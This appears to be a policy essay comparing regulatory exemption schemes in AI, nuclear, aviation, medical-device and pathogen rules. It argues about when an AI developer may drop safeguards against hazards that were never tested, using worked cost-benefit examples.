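CDC responded by urging laboratories to follow standard safety practices even with weakened strains and to watch for unexplained illness among their staff. It also urged doctors to ask patients about exposure at work. It didn't call for an end to the exclusion, and the government still excludes these strains.

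That was a reasonable response to a single death. Although CDC couldn't establish how the researcher was infected, gloves might have protected him, while an FBI check wouldn't have. But the government should also have updated its published reasons for the exclusion, which still cite the vaccines' good record and mention neither the death nor the danger to people with too much iron.

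## Should relief cover hazards that were never tested?

The exclusion for weakened plague bacteria covered a researcher with a disorder that the evidence had largely left out. Other safety rules have treated such gaps very differently.

| Scheme | Trigger for relief | Who judges | Scope of relief | Untested hazards | Duties that remain | What ends the relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, Appendix 2 | Model compares well with an accepted one | Company | Mostly one hazard at a time | No relief for a listed hazard without a comparison; overlooked hazards escape | Own evaluations, safeguards, monitoring, incident reports | Loss of the reference model, after up to six months |
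| AI Act, Article 6(3) | System plays a minor role in a decision | Provider | All high-risk duties | Relief covers them | Written assessment, registration | Change of purpose |
| SB 1047, June 2024 draft | Model lacks hazardous capabilities | Developer | Almost all of the bill's duties | Listed ones block relief without reasonable assurance; relief covers the rest | Two kinds of incident report | No explicit condition |
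| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Model falls below a threshold | OpenAI | One tracked category at a time | No threshold outside the tracked categories | Usage policies, refusals, monitoring | Significant gain in capability |
| Nuclear parts, 10 CFR 50.69 | Part contributes little to accident risk | Plant, by a method the NRC approves | Listed special treatment | Plant analyses them cautiously or keeps the requirements | Part must still work; inspections | Frequent failures, or a review |
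| Aircraft functions, as on the 737 MAX | Failure has a mild worst effect | Manufacturer, under FAA oversight | Stricter design and software checks | Boeing's rating left out alarms it hadn't simulated | Checks for the lower category | Design changes, though Boeing didn't update its analysis |
| Exempt medical devices | Device belongs to an exempt type | FDA defines the type; the maker judges the fit | Notification before sale | Relief covers them | Registration, quality rules, incident reports | New use or technology, or an FDA decision |
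| Excluded pathogen strains | Evidence shows that the strain is weak | Government | Select agent rules for one strain | Relief covers them | Other research rules and permits | Restored virulence or new evidence |

All eight schemes keep some duties in force, and in all but the pathogen scheme, the organisation that benefits from relief makes at least part of the judgement. The schemes differ most in what happens when evidence is missing. The nuclear rule has the clearest default, because a plant that can't show that a known hazard matters little must keep meeting its requirements. If nobody has thought of a hazard, people's protection depends on the remaining duties, which range from full incident reporting for exempt devices to little more than paperwork under Article 6(3).

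### Four possible rules

Suppose tests show that a model poses little biological or cyber risk, but nobody has tested it for manipulation. Its developer filters biology questions and hacking requests, watches for accounts that mass-produce political messages, and reports serious incidents. Four possible rules would treat these safeguards differently:

| Rule | Biology and hacking filters | Watch for political messages | Incident reporting |
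|---|---|---|---|
| Relief for everything | Developer may drop them | Developer may drop it | Developer may drop it |
| Relief only for tested hazards | Developer may drop them | Stays | Stays |
| Relief for an untested hazard if another analysis supports it | Developer may drop them | Developer may drop it if the analysis shows low risk | Stays |
| No relief until every listed hazard is tested | Stay until someone tests manipulation | Stays until then | Stays until then, but may go afterwards |

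The AI Act grants relief for all hazards when a company persuades the Commission that its large model poses no systemic risk. The EU code's waivers of outside evaluation come close to covering only tested hazards.

The nuclear rule accepts other kinds of analysis. An AI developer might argue that it sells its model only inside a program that translates engine manuals, and that users can't make the program write anything else. If this is true, then however persuasive the model is, it can't run a political campaign through that product.

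SB 1047 came closest to requiring developers to clear every listed hazard before getting any relief. Such a rule is strict about the wrong safeguards, although it looks like the strictest option. If nobody has tested a model for manipulation, the model must keep its biology filter, which does nothing to prevent manipulation. Once the developer has cleared the whole list, the rule can remove incident reporting, even though the list may have left out an important hazard.

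General safeguards such as incident reporting need separate treatment because each covers many hazards, including some that nobody has identified. A developer can never show that all these hazards are low, so a rule that requires evidence for every hazard a safeguard addresses would never exempt a developer from incident reporting. A legislature could still make reporting less work for low-risk models, for example by requiring a shorter form.

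### The argument for excluding untested hazards

The case for withholding relief from untested hazards has three premises:

1. Relief requires evidence that the risk is low.
2. A test is evidence only about the hazard it measures.
3. Without evidence, the ordinary duty stands.

If all three are true, a developer shouldn't get relief for a hazard that nobody has tested.

Requiring a developer to provide evidence before it gets relief is reasonable when lawmakers had a good reason to impose the duty, since the developer usually knows more about its model than anyone else. Most AI faces no such requirement. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), defends the Act's decision to leave spam filters, video games and most business software largely unregulated, on the grounds that the costs of regulating them would far exceed the benefits. The requirement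 therefore applies only to models that a trigger has already singled out, and it is justified only to the extent that the trigger is.

The EU's trigger may be becoming a weaker reason for suspicion. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU code said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years. Passing it is a good reason for suspicion if only ten models have done so, all near the frontier, but most of a group of 500 would be fairly ordinary, and the developer of the 400th could reasonably ask why it has to prove anything. The drafters' answer was to update the threshold and give companies a quick way to contest it, which seems better than granting relief without evidence.

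The code supports the demand for evidence. Its opening principles give precaution an important role where the science doesn't yet allow a complete assessment. But they also let companies use less advanced methods that can "conclusively" rule out a risk, so the evidence doesn't always have to come from a state-of-the-art test.

A test can give evidence about hazards it doesn't measure. For example, a programming test gives some information about hacking, because a model that can't write a working program will probably not write a good computer virus.

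Google went much further in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), a paper from the negotiations over the AI Act, arguing that benchmarks take account of a model's risks, "including risks that are not yet known". It compared these performance tests to crash tests for cars, and wanted any extra tier for advanced models to depend on them instead of on computing power, training data or number of users.

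The premise goes too far, because a test is direct evidence about the hazard it measures but only indirect evidence about hazards that depend on the same abilities. A crash test shows how well a car protects people in a collision, but not whether its exhaust is poisonous. Google also conceded in the same paper that a less capable model may pose more risk if someone uses it in a high-risk area or for malicious purposes, or releases it in a way that lets others remove its safety filters.

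**Without test evidence on a hazard, the developer's ordinary duties still apply.** The developer should usually bear the burden of this uncertainty because it can run the missing test, while the public can't. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* applies this default to access. If a system hasn't met the safety requirements of its tier, its users get the narrowest access that the tier allows, or the system moves provisionally to the next tier up until its developer supplies the evidence.

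This reasoning is weaker when no good test exists, because a developer might then have to keep a safeguard indefinitely, however harmless its model is. The default also protects people only if some existing duty addresses the hazard.

With these corrections, the argument supports withholding relief when there is no good evidence of any kind, rather than whenever there is no test. But developers may present weak arguments as analysis. Boeing argued on paper that repeated MCAS activations were no worse than one, and a simulator test would have exposed the mistake. A rule that accepts analysis in place of tests should therefore require the analysis to be conservative, as the nuclear rule does, and let an outsider check it.

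### Whether a weak model is weak at everything

A developer could still reply that a model that is weak at everything tested is probably weak at everything else. Google's defence of benchmarks and MAIAM's case for releasing low-capability models openly both rely on something like this argument. It is convincing for hazards that require a lot of skill, such as attacks with many difficult steps.

How capable a model is depends partly on how people use it. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe several ways to get more from a model without training a better one. Users can give it more computing power when it answers, connect it to tools, or combine it with data that its developer never had.

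Extra computing power or specialised data can greatly improve a model's performance. One technique that uses more computing power on each answer let a version of Qwen3 with only 4 billion parameters perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Goemans and colleagues also cite earlier research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. A developer that tested the small model with short answers and no extra data could honestly report a weakness that users would soon overcome.

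Two models can also be more dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a powerful agent that has no secret biological knowledge and a much weaker model trained on dangerous biological data. The agent might pass a biology test, and the weaker model might pass every test of general ability, but if the agent can consult the weaker model, it could do things neither could do alone.

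Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, take seriously the objection that the underlying model still limits what these additions can achieve. Many of the best-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, and most products built on such models don't extend what AI can do. They answer that cheap improvements let many more people reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the highest level stays the same.

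One proposal is for developers to test what a person could get out of the model with given resources and time. This is a better basis for relief than a single score. A company could show, for example, that a skilled team with $50,000 of computing power and three months couldn't make the model useful for hacking.

Even then, the result may provide little evidence about harms that require no particular skill, or about the model's propensities. Reducing one hazard could sometimes increase another, if a developer makes a model refuse more often and users respond by trusting it more.

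### When a safeguard is worth keeping

An example with invented figures shows how much the link between hazards matters. Suppose watching for political manipulation costs a developer $200,000 a year. If the model is dangerously manipulative, it would cause $20 million of harm a year without the safeguard, and the safeguard would prevent half of that. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerously manipulative. Keeping the safeguard pays if:

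*p* × 50% × $20 million > $200,000

This is true whenever *p* is above 2%.

Now suppose experts think that 5% of similar models are dangerously manipulative. The safeguard would then prevent $500,000 of expected harm, so it is worth keeping. The developer next tests the model for biology and hacking, and it passes, as 80% of models that aren't manipulative do. The value of the safeguard now depends on how many manipulative models would also pass:

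| Link between the hazards | Manipulative models that pass | Probability that this model is manipulative | Expected harm prevented per year | Does the safeguard pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 5.0% | $500,000 | Yes |
| Weak | 60% | 3.8% | $380,000 | Yes |
| Strong | 20% | 1.3% | $130,000 | No |
| Reversed | 95% | 5.9% | $590,000 | Yes |

When the link is strong, manipulative models that pass make up 1% of all models (20% of 5%), and non-manipulative models that pass make up 76% (80% of 95%). So about 1.3% of the models that pass are manipulative (1 in 77). The developer could then reasonably drop the safeguard without testing for manipulation.

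The safeguard is worth keeping only if more than 31% of manipulative models would pass the other tests. A developer that wants relief because its model passed those tests should therefore have to show that manipulative models usually fail them. It could use results from other models tested for all three hazards.

General safeguards need a different calculation because each one can reduce the harm from several hazards. Suppose incident reporting costs $50,000 a year and would prevent a tenth of the harm from each of ten untested hazards, each with a 1% chance of causing $20 million in harm a year. Reporting would save an expected $200,000 a year across all ten, four times its cost, but it would look too expensive if the hazards were considered one at a time, because it would save only $20,000 on each.

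The answer also depends on how bad the harm could be. If the manipulation could cause $20 billion of harm instead of $20 million, the same safeguard would be worth its cost even if the probability of that harm were only one in 50,000. Tests of biology and hacking could hardly show that the probability of harm from manipulation is lower than that, so a developer would need much more direct evidence before dropping a safeguard against a catastrophe.

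*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major AI framework has defined "acceptable risk" in measurable terms. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that companies will still have to assess and quantify risks themselves when they classify their systems under the AI Act.

The law may also require safeguards whose costs exceed their benefits. Teichmann interprets the Act's high-risk rules as requiring companies to reduce risk until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefits. If that meant a cost more than three times the benefit, the break-even probability in the example would fall from 2% to about 0.7%. The developer would then have to keep the safeguard even when the link between the hazards was strong.

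A more basic criticism is that nobody knows the probability of an untested hazard, so the calculation starts from a guess. Kee and Johnson (2016), in *Review of PRA in Regulated Power Reactor Applications*, quote a related warning from the philosophers Neelke Doorn and Sven Ove Hansson that engineers who rely on nuclear power risk models may pay too much attention to dangers whose likelihood they can estimate. In the AI example, a company might carefully weigh the harms it can count and treat the others as zero.

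Doorn and Hansson consider these models indispensable for deciding which safety measures to prioritise, but want engineers to keep fixed safety margins as well. The AI example can be useful in a similarly limited way, because the break-even figure of 2% doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of the probability. A regulator can ask the developer to defend the claim that the true probability is below 2%, and keep the safeguard if the developer can't.

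### Hazard lists that never end

Another objection is that people can always think of one more hazard, so a rule that excludes untested hazards would never grant any relief. Google similarly complained that lawmakers can't write proportionate requirements for general-purpose AI without first saying which risks worry them. It also called outside testing "regardless of identified risk" unworkable.

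This objection wrongly assumes that each new hazard adds a new duty. Suppose a law contains eight specific safeguards and four general ones. If someone imagines a hundredth hazard, the law still contains 12 safeguards, and the new hazard doesn't make a specific safeguard necessary unless that safeguard addresses it. A developer that has cleared its model for biological hazards can drop the biology filter, however many other hazards people think of. The objection does succeed against a rule that grants no relief until every hazard is tested, at least if anyone can keep adding hazards to the list.

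It also counts somewhat against vague duties. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that regulators start mostly with broad principles, such as requiring advanced AI to be safe and secure, and probably make the rules more specific over time. They argue that risks from advanced AI are poorly understood, and that specific rules soon become outdated and encourage companies to tick boxes.

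A general duty to be safe doesn't separate hazards, so a developer can't easily get relief from it for one hazard at a time. A regulator that starts with principles would have to decide case by case how far to relax safeguards for a low-risk model. Schuett and colleagues want regulators and outsiders to supervise companies closely during this period and to build expertise urgently. Without that expertise, the regulator might not notice which hazards a company had left out, and a broad principle could easily turn into relief for every hazard.

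### Costs for small and open-weight developers

Safeguards that barely affect a large company can seriously burden a small one. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warns that defining frontier models too broadly makes special regulation less targeted, while defining them too narrowly leaves out systems that may be risky. It wants the category to stay limited to the relatively few models whose abilities justify exceptional rules.

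Better analysis is also expensive. Kee and Johnson estimated in 2016 that a nuclear site with two reactors spent about $1 million a year maintaining its risk model. They put the five-year cost of a fire model at between $2.2 million and $6.3 million. They also reported an industry consensus that these fire models substantially overestimated the danger. If AI regulators demand equally elaborate analysis, large companies will get relief that small ones can't afford to qualify for.

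Regulators can lower these costs without assuming that a small company's model is safe. They could publish cheap standard tests, let companies with similar enough models share the results of one analysis, or reduce the work a duty requires. The EU code's opening principles favour simplified compliance for smaller companies, which seems sensible, but also suggest exempting those companies from some reporting. Exempting them from incident reports would be a poor choice, because a company with few incidents would save little money and the public would lose its best chance of learning about an unexpected hazard.

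MAIAM acknowledges that open-weight models, which anyone can download, let people use AI privately, adapt it to neglected languages and audit it independently. But once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor how they use it or withdraw it. If a law requires the developer to keep monitoring for manipulation because nobody has tested for it, the developer can't comply, so the law would in practice ban the release.

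That might be right for a very dangerous model, but a legislature should make that decision openly, not by accident. For weaker models, it could accept evidence the developer can collect before release instead of requiring monitoring. The developer might fine-tune the model for manipulation and test the result, or show that the model is no more manipulative than those people can already download. The developer could also give users an address for reporting problems, although it couldn't recall the model if they found one.

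### Developers who would rather not know

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that if regulation applies only to models with known dangerous properties, developers have a "perverse" reason not to investigate or disclose those properties. This matters because the public depends on large developers for much of what it knows about advanced AI.

Their criticism concerns rules that impose duties once a company finds a danger, so a company that doesn't look avoids them. Limiting relief to tested hazards largely reverses this incentive, because the duties already apply and a company that doesn't test has to keep them. Relief for all hazards is worse, because a company that has qualified on two hazards has nothing to gain from examining a third.

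Companies again have an incentive not to look for hazards that aren't yet on the list. Suppose an employee suspects that a model makes teenagers emotionally dependent on it and wants to write a memo about it. If the company gets relief only after clearing every known hazard, it could lose all of its relief because of the memo until somebody designs and runs a test. If relief is granted hazard by hazard, the company would at most have to add a safeguard against dependence, so it would have much less reason to discourage the employee, though still some.

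Regulators could reduce this incentive by adding newly discovered hazards to every company's list, so that no company gains by being the last to notice. SB 1047's rule on foreseeable risks was somewhat similar, because a developer couldn't rely on its exemption if it had missed a danger a competitor had already identified. Regulators could also let a company that reports a new hazard keep its relief for other hazards while it investigates.

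Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that large developers might have to report at fixed intervals whether they have found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of their models, and which tests they used. A company that hadn't looked for any would have to admit it, which should at least be embarrassing.

### Rules for companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main proposal is that rules should apply mostly to companies. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. The rules could then cover everything the company does, including how it vets staff, protects secret algorithms and tests each model.

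One argument compares AI companies with banks. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one by one. But a bank's failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so American regulators supervise the whole bank. A widely used AI model is more like the bank's product, because new attacks keep appearing and the developer has to keep defending against them.

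This approach also avoids disputes over what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to other software, and a rule for each "new model" has to define which of these changes count. Under this approach, a company must disclose major new capabilities whether it calls the change a new model or an update. A company might try to stay below the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan note that courts and regulators have long had ways to treat related companies as one.

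Relief is still needed, however. A company that spends $5 billion a year may also sell a small model that sorts photographs, and it will want fewer safeguards for that model than for its best one. Somebody has to decide which hazards the company must examine before it gets relief.

Like SB 53's revenue threshold, a spending threshold would give smaller companies relief without requiring any evidence about their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a threshold could leave out too much if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer for those models, though they would invest heavily in making infrastructure more resilient. Goemans and colleagues add that company-level rules work poorly for open-weight models and for development by many loosely connected people. If these rules include licences, they may also favour established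 companies.

The two approaches can work together, and neither Ball and Ramakrishnan nor Goemans and colleagues treat company-level rules as a complete solution. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* likewise describes several kinds of threshold, based on the developer, the model's cost, its abilities, or its effects, such as how many commercial users depend on it. User numbers matter for hazards that require little skill. Google rejected them as a measure of risk because millions of people may use a model for trivial tasks, which is a good reason not to make them the only trigger.

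Rules could sensibly apply general safeguards to the company and specific ones to each model. A large developer would then have to report incidents, protect its employees' ability to raise concerns, and look for new hazards, however its models scored on tests. It could still drop a biology filter from a model shown to pose little biological risk. Smaller developers would need a simpler version of the general duties, because otherwise an unexpected hazard in one of their models might be discovered only after it had harmed many people.
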